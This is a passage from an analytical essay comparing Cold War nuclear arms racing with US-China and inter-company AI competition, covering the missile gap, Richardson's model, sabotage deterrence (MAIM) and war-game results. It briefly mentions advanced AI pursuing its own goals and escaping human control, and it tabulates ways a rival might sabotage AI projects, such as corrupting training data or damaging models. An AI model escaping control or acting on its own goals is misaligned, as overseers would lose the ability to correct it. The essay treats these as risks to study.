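After the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, American officials debated whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which Vaynman and Williams (2005) put at roughly 1,000 times the power of the earlier bombs. A committee of scientists led by J. Robert Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme. Most of its members argued that the large American stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate reply if the Soviet Union built and used the weapon. In Jervis's terms, they thought the United States would lose little by being exploited.

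Supporters of the hydrogen bomb, including the physicist Edward Teller, thought a Soviet monopoly on it would be intolerable. President Truman sided with them in January 1950. The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1953.

The leader therefore raced out of fear even though it had more than 200 times as many warheads as the follower. American restraint might not have changed Soviet policy either. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (2001), Jervis found it hard to imagine any reasonable American effort that would have persuaded Stalin to forgo nuclear weapons. Stalin was unlikely to feel safe while only capitalist countries could build them. But he also needed foreign enemies to justify his absolute power at home, so reassurance would not have removed all his reasons for hostility.

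### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. Over the next four years many American officials and politicians feared that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles, even though the United States had about ten times as many warheads throughout and a much larger bomber force.

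The American *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) largely ended the scare. It concluded that Soviet propaganda had carefully cultivated an image of great missile strength, while most of the Soviet ability to strike the United States lay in bombers and submarines. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented, estimating that the Soviet Union already had about 50 ICBM launchers and would have about 250 by mid-1963. A later *National Intelligence Estimate* put the number of launchers in October 1963 at only 105 to 120.

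Much of the leader's alarm thus came from the follower's attempt to hide its weakness. Soviet leaders may have hoped that boasting would deter an attack, but it also strengthened the case for a large American missile force. A vulnerable follower can therefore set off a spiral without building much.

The Soviet Union did keep building even though it had no early prospect of parity. Between 1957 and 1962 its stockpile grew fivefold, yet the American lead widened from about 5,800 warheads to 24,000. This supports the second part of the claim about AI, that a follower will build hard even when it is far behind. It does not show whether the Soviet Union acted from fear.

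### The Soviet build-up

In 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba. Portland State University's *U.S.-USSR Strategic Forces, 1962* puts the Soviet arsenal at the time at about 300 strategic warheads and the American arsenal at more than 6,000. The deployment would have doubled the Soviet missile force and was much quicker than building enough ICBMs to catch up.

Khrushchev's motive for putting missiles in Cuba looks offensive or defensive depending on how far back one traces it. According to Jervis, recent scholarship suggested that he wanted them partly to put pressure on the Western position in Berlin, which was an offensive aim. But he wanted that pressure largely for defensive reasons, to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany. The question of whether a follower is acting from fear or greed may therefore have no single answer,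 even when historians have the documents.

After Khrushchev withdrew the missiles from Cuba, Soviet ICBM warheads rose from 38 at the end of 1962 to 1,338 at the end of 1969. The defeat may have made the build-up more urgent, but the programme was already under way. American intelligence found in 1963 that the Soviet Union had begun all 18 of its known ICBM complexes before December 1961.

The timing of the Soviet buildup fits well with a follower acting out of fear. American ICBM warheads increased from 60 to 952 between 1961 and 1964, and the Soviet force grew fastest a few years later. But the Soviet Union kept building after it had become much safer. By October 1972 it had 1,527 ICBM launchers, according to the CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack*, while the United States had stopped at 1,054.

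The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to Pentagon figures quoted in Tsui's *Number of Nuclear Warheads* (2000). *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) dates the world peak to 1986, at more than 70,000. At least 38,000 of those were therefore not American, and nearly all of them were Soviet. In Richardson's model, a follower with no grievance and the same burden as the leader overtakes it only if it answers each of the leader's weapons with more than one of its own. It is possible that fear made the Soviet Union respond that strongly, but ambition or pressure from its military would also explain why it overtook the United States.

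### Did each side react to the other?

Robert McNamara, the American Secretary of Defense, gave the best-known account of the nuclear build-up in a speech in September 1967. He argued that whatever the superpowers intended, each one's build-up, or even the prospect of it, triggered a reaction by the other. In 1961 the United States did not know how many missiles Moscow would build, so it prepared for a large force that did not appear. It built more weapons than it needed, and McNamara thought the Soviet build-up of the 1960s was partly a reaction to them.

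The strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked this account in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974). If the United States had armed because it exaggerated the Soviet threat, its forecasts should have been too high. He compared the forecasts American defence secretaries had made since 1962 with what the Soviet Union later deployed, and found that the forecasts were usually too low. American spending on strategic forces had also fallen, which is hard to reconcile with a self-reinforcing race.

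Other evidence supports him on both points. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* acknowledges that estimates in the 1960s understated how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile forces. Norris and Cochran show that the total explosive power of the American stockpile fell by almost half between 1960 and 1961, even as the number of warheads rose.

But Wohlstetter's forecasts begin just after the missile gap, when forecasts of Soviet forces had been too high. Forecasts were too high again in the 1970s. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) describes projections that the Soviet Union would have as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. The actual number in 1985 was about 7,150, according to Norris and Cochran. American officials had again grown alarmed while their country was ahead in total strategic warheads.

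The choice of measure also affects whether the leader appears to have dropped out of the race or sped up. The United States stopped adding ICBMs in 1967, but it then fitted several warheads to many of its missiles. By the Pentagon's count, its strategic warheads rose from about 4,000 in 1970 to 8,900 in 1976.

Wohlstetter's evidence is also mainly about American behaviour. It weakens the idea that the United States built weapons because it kept overestimating the Soviet Union, but the Soviet Union could still have been reacting to the United States. The Soviet Union of the 1960s may therefore be a case of a frightened follower without a full spiral.

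The peace researcher Dieter Senghaas, whom Smith quotes, rejected the action-reaction idea more completely. He held that each superpower's armaments policy followed its own internal demands. This probably goes too far for the 1960s, when the size of the American force obviously concerned Soviet planners. It better fits the later Soviet build-up, which continued long after the United States had stopped adding missiles.

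### Jervis on the Cold War

In 2001, with some Soviet archives open, Jervis asked whether the Cold War had been a security dilemma. He thought behaviour alone could rarely settle the question, because the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss. If it had been, the archives should show that both sides mainly wanted to keep what they had and would have welcomed ways to make each other safer.

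For the Cold War as a whole, he concluded that they did not. The conflict was at root a clash of social systems. Soviet leaders did not plan to conquer Western Europe, but they believed that history was moving towards communism and that they had a duty to help it along. American leaders would gladly have kept the world as it was, but they thought this impossible, so they tried to reduce Soviet influence, which looked much like expansion to the Soviets.

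Fear also made both governments more careful in confrontations such as the Cuban missile crisis, rather than driving them to escalate as a spiral requires. Each settled for less than it might have won.

Jervis saw a better case for a security dilemma in the arms competition, at least after the Soviet Union acquired a secure second strike (the ability to answer any nuclear attack with a devastating one) in the mid-1960s. From then on, both sides sought superiority mainly because of "nightmares of inferiority", which their armed forces encouraged, rather than to coerce each other. Mutual security became possible only when leaders on both sides gave up hope of superiority.

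The Cold War is hard to use as evidence about unequal vulnerability because the security dilemma best fits the period when the rivals were becoming equals. The Soviet Union was most exposed under Stalin, when its fear was mixed with ideology and the needs of a dictatorship.

### Who compares AI with nuclear weapons

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) likens the present to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He considers Chinese insecurity rational because the United States has models such as Claude Mythos and China does not.

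The Soviet Union was not ready to discuss limits on its forces until it had caught up, but Ferguson thinks China needs to negotiate now because it is behind. The Soviet precedent suggests that being behind may instead lead a country to refuse, since a limit could make its inferiority permanent. The Soviet Union did sign a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, when it had about a seventh as many warheads as the United States. That treaty did not cap either side's weapons, which may be why a country that was behind could accept it.

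*AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious. It describes the early Cold War as perhaps the closest historical parallel, mainly because a group of powerful new technologies forced governments to rethink security. It adds that general-purpose technologies have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons have. For example, the marine chronometer, a clock for commercial navigation, also let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them.

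Others reject the comparison. The political scientist Michael Horowitz has likened AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a weapon. The defence analyst Paul Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race, although he worried that competition would lead militaries to neglect safety. Both objections concern what AI is, but whether arms-race theory applies depends on how rivals measure, pay for and copy it.

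### Counting, watching and having enough

The superpowers could count missiles and warheads, which let them compare their arsenals and later limit them, but AI capability has no comparable unit. Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring how fast a country can produce AI output of a given quality, and how quickly its government could redirect the computing power behind it in an emergency. These measures would help, but better algorithms can greatly increase what the same chips can do. Counting chips could therefore mislead governments, as counting missiles did once each missile carried several warheads.

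AI development is also harder for rivals to observe than missile deployment was. From 1960 American satellites could photograph Soviet missile sites, which helped end the mistaken fear of a missile gap within about a year. Satellites cannot show what a data centre is used for, and Pruet and colleagues warn that AI might make important military discoveries in a small data centre that would be essentially impossible to observe from outside. A mistaken fear of falling behind in AI could therefore last longer.

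In nuclear theory, a country has enough weapons once it can destroy its attacker after absorbing a first strike, which McNamara called assured destruction. Further weapons add little to its safety. McNamara said that 400 one-megaton weapons would kill a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of its industry. The United States had 31,255 warheads that year. So governments went far beyond the threshold even though it was fairly well defined.

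AI has a comparable level for some purposes. A country may need only enough capability to find and repair most of the flaws in its own software. For other purposes, it needs to be better than its rival. Pruet and colleagues give the example of military planning, in which a move can look attractive for several steps and then turn out to be a trap. A side that can plan further ahead can set traps that its opponent cannot see. However good the opponent becomes, it is vulnerable again if its rival improves further. A frightened follower could therefore stop well short of parity for purposes like software repair, but not for those like military planning.

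The wish for superiority transfers more easily to AI, since it does not depend on the technology. Ferguson notes that the Trump administration's stated strategy is to achieve "global AI dominance", and that Anthropic wants the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. If Jervis is right about the Cold War, such a goal keeps a rival insecure even when the leader adopts it for protection.

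### Profit, ownership and copying

In Richardson's model, the burden of arms stops the race. A nuclear arsenal earns no money, but AI earns commercial revenue, which lightens that burden. In the earlier example of the frightened follower, with *l* at 0.9, lowering both countries' burdens from 1 to 0.7 raises the leader's stock from 3.1 to 10.8 and the follower's from 2.8 to 13.8. At a burden of 0.6 or less, the two stocks never settle. A modest fear could therefore sustain a much larger build-up in AI than in warheads.

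The profit motive also makes it harder to tell whether fear is driving AI development. A country with no rivals would have no reason to build nuclear weapons, but it would still build AI. Rapid growth in AI spending is therefore much weaker evidence of a security dilemma than the Soviet missile build-up was.

Ferguson doubts that civilian uses of AI will remain dominant, pointing out that the world now has about 12,300 nuclear warheads but only 436 working power reactors. The comparison is misleading because one reactor is a far larger investment than one warhead. More importantly, civilian demand for AI arrived before most of its military uses, whereas nuclear technology was used for weapons before it was used for power.

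Private companies own most frontier AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start. Pruet and colleagues report that private investment in American AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024, and that leading cloud companies were spending several times as much on computing infrastructure in 2025. The Pentagon's 2025 budget for research, development and testing was about $140 billion. A government may therefore be unable to slow its side of the race by cutting its own budget.

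Private ownership also increases the number of rivals. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even if every pair of them would be stable alone. Suppose each rival has a burden of 1 and a reaction of 0.6 to each of the others. A race between two rivals settles because each one's reaction is smaller than its burden. With three, each has a combined reaction of 1.2, which exceeds its burden, so the race never settles. This matters only if companies react to one another as frightened states do.

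AI is much easier to copy than nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American bomb project and still needed four years to match the first atomic test, partly because it had to produce the nuclear material. *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (National Academies, 1997) found that the Soviet Union trailed the United States by 6 to 10 years in the number of weapons during the build-up. Anthropic, by contrast, expected other companies to match Mythos within about a year.

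Easy copying shortens the time the follower is exposed, which should ease its fear. But even a follower that feels no fear will see its capability rise in step with the leader's, because each advance by the leader gives it more to imitate. An analyst who fitted Richardson's equations to AI could mistake this imitation for a strong reaction to a threat.

### Speed and danger to the builder

The mistaken belief in a missile gap lasted about four years, and the follower's largest build-up came after it ended. In AI, a mistake that lasted four years would span several generations of models. Leaders would have to act on worse information and have less time to notice that a rival was only reacting to them.

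AI could also speed up other kinds of military research. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, before the last of America's planned new missile submarines had gone on its first patrol, the field would have made a century of progress at today's pace. This scenario is not a forecast, but it illustrates why a follower might worry about a lead before the leader has turned it into a weapon.

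If AI helps to build better AI, an early lead could grow on its own, an effect that Richardson's model doesn't include. Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator, whom Smith cites, argued that technologies with increasing returns make the dominant country more dominant and give weaker ones a reason to turn to different weapons. A follower that is far behind might then respond to the leader's AI with more missiles or sabotage instead of more AI. This is a serious problem for the claim that exposure leads the follower to race in the same technology.

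The most hopeful difference between nuclear weapons and advanced AI may be the danger to the builder. Nuclear weapons can explode by accident, but they do not pursue goals of their own, as advanced AI might. The risk of losing control of AI adds to the burden of building it. In the example with the frightened follower, raising both sides' burdens from 1 to 1.5 would cut the leader's stock from 3.1 to 1.6 and the follower's from 2.8 to 1.0.

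But, as Tan found, fear of disaster can speed up a race if each side trusts its own precautions more than its rival's.

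## Whether a lead in AI could undo nuclear deterrence and invite attack

A follower's vulnerability depends on what a leader with much better AI could do to it. China's nuclear weapons protect it from conquest unless AI lets the leader neutralize them. Some writers think it could, and that a follower that expected this might attack the leader's AI projects instead of trying to match them.

### The case for a decisive advantage

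In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research about 100 times as fast as a person. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, the developer would do a decade of work in a year, and a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang is the founder of Scale AI. They describe two levels of military advantage that such a lead might bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could, for example, wreck a rival's power grid and water supply with a cyberweapon, but the rival could still answer with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also escape retaliation. Its AI might locate the rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a defence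 that shot down any missiles that survived a first strike.

The leader could also lose control of its superintelligence, which would endanger the follower, so the follower has reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails. Hendrycks and colleagues think that officials who dread falling behind might accept a more than 10 per cent risk of losing control. Before the first atomic test, by contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of setting the atmosphere on fire.

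### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any project that might give a rival a monopoly. If the leader knows this, it may not start such a project. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The idea of attacking early has a precedent in the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

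The follower could choose from a ladder of increasingly severe actions. Each has a drawback.

| Step | What the attacker might do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| **Espionage** | Read developers' messages and break into their devices | Shows what the leader is building, but not what it will lead to |
| **Covert sabotage** | Corrupt training data, damage the model or make chips fail | The leader may take it for bad luck, so it gives no warning |
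| **Open cyberattack** | Shut down a data centre's cooling or power | The leader can repair the damage |
| **Physical attack** | Strike data centres or their power plants | Could start a war |
| **Wider hostilities** | Threaten targets unrelated to AI | Could start a larger war |

A leader in AI would struggle to protect its data centres. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and hackers or disloyal employees could still damage it. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, making clear in advance how each side would escalate, and allowing inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only runs consumer services.

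If sabotage worked, it would cost the follower less than matching the leader's AI, and it would lower the follower's trust threshold. An exposed follower might then spend its money on spies and hackers rather than on frontier models, which would contradict the claim that exposure leads it to build them.

Deterring a rival from advancing in AI is only loosely like nuclear deterrence. Neither superpower needed to launch a nuclear attack to keep its economy running, whereas AI companies make money by improving their models. A state that is behind and wants to stop them may therefore have to carry out its threat, perhaps many times. In the first model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but they are in a prisoner's dilemma and sabotage each other instead. *Promoting Stability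 on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would leave states in constant danger of pre-emptive attack.

### What the follower can see and when it would act

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. China therefore sabotages American AI badly enough to delay it by at least six months.
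3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war.

Delaney puts the probability of the first claim at about 70 per cent, and of each of the other two at about 60 per cent if the earlier claims hold. That makes the chance of all three about 25 per cent. These are one researcher's guesses, but raising each to 80 per cent would still make the chance of all three only about 50 per cent.

China would first have difficulty knowing how close the United States was. Delaney expects China to follow American progress closely, because American developers probably cannot keep its spies out. But influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so China might have good information and still misjudge where the work was heading. A sudden breakthrough in algorithms could also leave it too little time to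 react.

Weak security can also give the follower less reason to attack. If its spies can get close enough to sabotage a model, they may be able to steal it, which could let the follower keep up by copying. However, China might not have enough computing power to make full use of a stolen model.

It is also unclear what would trigger an attack. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so the leader could enlarge its data centres and training runs a little at a time without ever giving the follower an obvious moment to act. Delaney replies that a vague threat can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country would ever shoot.

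The comparison is limited because a Russian military aircraft over a NATO country is plainly out of place, while a large training run is routine. Outsiders can seldom tell what a data centre is for, so the follower might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

Escalation is the most serious objection. China would probably begin with cyberattacks, which states already carry out against one another, and this would leave time to negotiate. If the cyberattacks failed, China's next steps would cause physical damage on American soil. The United States might retaliate, or spread its AI training across many sites and continue. It might also assume that China was bluffing, since many of China's past "final warnings" led to little action. Delaney thinks American leaders would be more likely to back down if China offered to limit its own AI too.

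Inequality makes it harder for the leader to deter sabotage. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller suggests that a state that is losing the race might be willing to sacrifice its own AI projects to destroy its rival's better ones. A threat to respond in kind would do little to deter it, so the leader would have to threaten something worse. But American AI is spread over many companies and sites, so an attack large enough to cripple it would be hard to disguise and would risk nuclear retaliation.

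### Why a nuclear-armed follower would stay dangerous

James Fearon, another political scientist in Kreps and colleagues' collection, doubts that even superintelligence would free a state from nuclear deterrence. Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, he argues that nuclear weapons transformed international politics because a state can use them against an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. The United States has thousands more warheads, yet it has not been able to make North Korea stop developing nuclear weapons. Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let one nuclear power conquer another.

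To escape this situation, a leader would have to destroy nearly all of the follower's nuclear weapons before the follower could use them, or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of things would have to go right, and the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation against the real enemy. Suppose a strike has 1,000 independent steps and fails if any step fails. If each step works 99.9 per cent of the time, the strike succeeds 37 per cent of the time. Raising the reliability of each step to 99.99 per cent raises the strike's chance of success to 90 per cent, which still leaves one chance in ten of nuclear retaliation. Backup systems would improve the odds, but without a realistic test the attacker could not be sure of them.

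The follower can make the task harder still by scattering its weapons and surrounding them with decoys. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, China could put missile submarines in Qinghai Lake, far from any foreign navy. The follower can also make some decisions at random. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose between two plans, no AI, however intelligent, can predict the choice, because it lacks the necessary information.

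A cyberattack would probably disable the follower's command systems only temporarily, so the leader would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The follower could reduce the danger by disconnecting these systems from outside networks and protecting its orders with printed tables of random codes.

Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence is even less likely. Hypersonic missiles and weapons released from orbit can change course unpredictably, and cheap decoys can overwhelm the defender's sensors. Nuclear weapons also don't have to travel by missile. Smugglers bring large quantities of drugs into well-guarded countries, and a desperate state might bring in small nuclear devices the same way. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

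Fearon therefore thinks that being first to AGI would not bring a sudden military advantage that could justify panic, a costly race or a preventive attack. He worries more that AI will help terrorists make biological weapons and help propagandists destroy public trust. Even if an AI could defeat every countermeasure, for instance by controlling the minds of a country's generals, racing to build it would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it.

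This is a strong argument against the idea that an AI lead would soon let the United States conquer China. It does not remove all of China's reasons for fear:

- **Countermeasures take time.** If the leader's AI improved quickly, the follower might be exposed until it had moved or rebuilt its forces. Some of the remedies are also frightening in themselves, especially nuclear devices hidden in a rival's cities.
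- **Nuclear threats are most believable when survival is at stake.** Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side willing to run the greater risk wins. The leader's AI could still give it an advantage in a dispute that mattered less to the follower.
- **Nuclear weapons cannot deter an AI that has escaped human control.** Fearon takes no position on this danger, which is half of the case for sabotage. A follower could feel safe from American conquest and still want to stop an American project it considered reckless.

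Fearon's countermeasures also fit Brito and Intriligator's point that a follower far behind may turn to different weapons instead of racing in the same technology.

### What leaders believe

Mueller argues that leaders' expectations about AI matter more for stability than how quickly it arrives or what it can actually do. Preventive attack (an attack to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have) becomes likely only if leaders have a motive and deterrence fails. Leaders could have a motive if they mistakenly believed that the United States was about to dominate the world. Japan's leaders attacked a much stronger United States in 1941 out of similar desperation.

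A simple calculation shows how much these beliefs could matter. Let *q* be the chance, in the follower's opinion, that the leader's project will bring dominance, and *s* the chance that sabotage would prevent this. If *L* is what the follower would lose under the leader's dominance and *R* is the expected cost of retaliation, sabotage is worthwhile when

*q* × *s* × *L* > *R*

Suppose *s* is 0.4, *L* is 100 and *R* is 10. The follower attacks if it thinks the chance of dominance is above 25 per cent. Now suppose it accepts Fearon's argument that its nuclear weapons would preserve its independence, so *L* is only 30. It then attacks only if it thinks the chance is above 83 per cent. Two governments with the same intelligence reports could therefore make opposite decisions.

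The threat of sabotage that MAIM relies on is believable only if the follower thinks the leader's AI could destroy it, but that belief also makes a real attack more likely.

Mueller also gives reasons why China might not attack. It might prefer to copy American advances and put them to better use, or it might doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private company had built. Fear of a major war has also restrained great powers for decades. Small, secret attacks are harder to deter because the victim may not know whom to punish, but an attack small enough to hide may not achieve much.

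Mueller advises the leader to harden its AI industry against attack, look for ways to reassure its rival and avoid exaggerating what AGI could do. Avoiding exaggeration is difficult when companies attract investment by promising a revolution. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) urge the United States to put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race, mainly by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter a rival's military AI. Many such measures would protect the leader without threatening the follower. In an interview for RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger described some fears about AGI as self-induced.

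### A long approach or a quick one

In her own contribution to Kreps and colleagues' collection, Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the superpowers contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Developing AGI faster would shorten the dangerous period before it arrives. Once it existed, AGI might also help governments predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, and so avoid blundering into war.

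The argument depends on openness as well as speed. Kreps assumes that governments and leading companies could see enough of each other's test results and computing power to follow each other's progress. But Kreps acknowledges that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its work while its rival hides its own may fall behind. The missile gap supports the case for openness better than the case for speed, because satellite photographs corrected the mistake, rather than faster missile-building.

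The uncertainty might not end when AGI arrived. Delaney notes that superintelligence has no clear threshold and that the size of the gap is what matters. Governments could spend years arguing about whether a rival had crossed the threshold, and then about how far past it the rival had gone.

The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed itself is the danger. Companies in a hurry test their models for days or weeks, when some used to take months. Governments may have only weeks to judge whether a rival is about to neutralise their nuclear weapons, whereas the superpowers had years to develop hotlines and rules for managing crises. A quick transition would shorten the period of doubt for a vulnerable state that is behind, but it would also leave that state less time to disperse its forces or learn that its fears were mistaken.

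### What happens in simulation games

No country has yet faced this choice over superintelligence, so researchers have studied it through role-play. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues developed *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which typically four teams play technology companies and governments, such as those of the United States and China. By 2024 its facilitators had run 43 games over four years. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the facilitators found that the companies generally race each other, and that they emphasise safety to governments but often neglect it internally. In the games, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. Chip supply disruptions slow the race and make it less stable, but do not stop it.

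RAND designed a game called Breakwater to study preventive attack more directly. RAND uses it to explore when rivals might use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down, and how their beliefs about the timing of AGI affect the risks they take (*Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, 2026). RAND treats the lessons from early plays as initial observations and hypotheses.

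RAND has also run a larger series of exercises, in which American policymakers, researchers and industry leaders respond to an imaginary AI crisis. Girven reports 52 sessions using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours. Each session lasts two hours, so the average is about 13 players per session. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) examines one of the scenarios. Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. This fits Mueller's point about beliefs, although hawkish players may have been more inclined to believe in such an advantage.

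These games can reveal options that planners have overlooked and show how a frightened government might persuade itself to attack, but they cannot show how likely an attack is, because the players will not suffer if it goes wrong. The results also depend on the rules. If a game lets the first team to build powerful AI dominate the others, a team that is behind has an obvious reason to attack, but its decision to do so is no evidence that real AI would bring dominance.

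The players' nationality could also affect the results. Americans who play China's leaders may attack simply because, like the Americans Ames and colleagues studied, they expect China to escalate. The results would then reflect how Americans see China more than what China would do.

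## Whether the model fits companies

Companies do not invade one another, so the security dilemma applies to them only if "security" means something other than safety from attack. An AI developer competes for revenue, chips, skilled staff and influence over how others build AI, and can lose any of these to a rival. Its founders may also fear that a less careful company will build superintelligence first and endanger everyone.

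These two fears should produce different behaviour. When a rival becomes more careful, a company that fears carelessness should be relieved even if the rival also becomes richer, while a company that fears losing business gains nothing unless the extra care slows the rival down.

### What a company can lose

A company that falls behind can specialise, merge with a competitor or close, and its staff can find other jobs. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* points out that limited liability caps shareholders' losses at what they invested. In Jervis's terms, this limits the cost of being exploited, as Britain's geography once did. Limited liability also gives shareholders less reason for caution, because they would not bear all the losses from a disaster their company caused.

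Heavy spending commitments make falling behind more dangerous. According to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, almost the same as two months earlier. Four of its contracts for computing power total about $710 billion over several years, or 14 times that revenue. OpenAI did not confirm the revenue figure and said its sales to businesses had doubled in the third quarter.

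OpenAI's bills are so large that it may not survive a long period in second place. Google can pay for AI out of its other businesses, so it has a wider margin of safety. The two companies are unequally vulnerable, but the danger is to OpenAI's business.

### Companies founded to counter a leader

The best evidence of the other fear comes from OpenAI's early emails, which became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." The year before, Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AGI laboratory. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015.

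Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress." In 2017 Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI with Musk, told him that the company existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which they both feared DeepMind's Demis Hassabis might create. Sutskever added that Musk's plan for controlling OpenAI could make Musk a dictator instead.

These emails fit the claim about unequal vulnerability well. The founders feared what the leader might do with its power, and they started building from far behind. But Altman was writing to a potential funder who already feared DeepMind, and the lawyers in the case chose which emails to present. The emails are also much better evidence of what the founders felt than of what DeepMind intended.

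The founders' reasoning also depends on the belief that nobody can stop AI. Without it, the natural response to a dangerous developer in the lead would be to campaign against the technology. OpenAI still held a version of this belief in 2023, when its *Planning for AGI and beyond* described stopping AGI forever as neither possible nor desirable.

OpenAI then gained commercial reasons to race, because it needed money to keep up. Musk warned in 2018 that without billions of dollars a year, OpenAI had no chance of being relevant compared with DeepMind. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm and took a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, so a laboratory founded largely out of fear now had investors who expected a return.

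OpenAI's *Mission culture values*, a copy of its 2018 Charter, argues that the company must be at the cutting edge of AI because safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. OpenAI also promised there to stop competing with a careful, well-intentioned project that came close to AGI first, typically once that project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A company that feared only a careless winner would keep that promise. OpenAI's more recent *Our principles* says only that the company expects periods when it will need to work with other AGI efforts to solve safety problems before going further.

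Anthropic's founders were reacting to OpenAI in turn. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, and several colleagues left to start Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the aim as a "race to the top", in which one company shows that careful practices are possible and market forces push others to copy them. For example, Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

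On this account, Anthropic needed to stay near the frontier to influence other companies, whether or not it felt vulnerable to them. It also had a commercial reason to move quickly. In an investor presentation that TechCrunch obtained in 2023, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

Amodei acknowledges that the race to the top works best for a company that is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this is a bad tradeoff, because Anthropic's effort to lead makes others race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and even the best current safety practices are badly inadequate.

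Fear can therefore create new competitors as well as speed up existing ones. People worried about DeepMind founded OpenAI, and people dissatisfied with OpenAI founded Anthropic. Fear rarely creates new states. If Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are right about the effect of extra rivals, each new firm can make the race more dangerous even when its founders mean well.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

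Leading developers publish frameworks that set out which safeguards they will use as their models become more dangerous. Several of these frameworks let a company do less if its rivals do less.

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety." Google DeepMind's February 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* was looser, stating that the company's use of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols."

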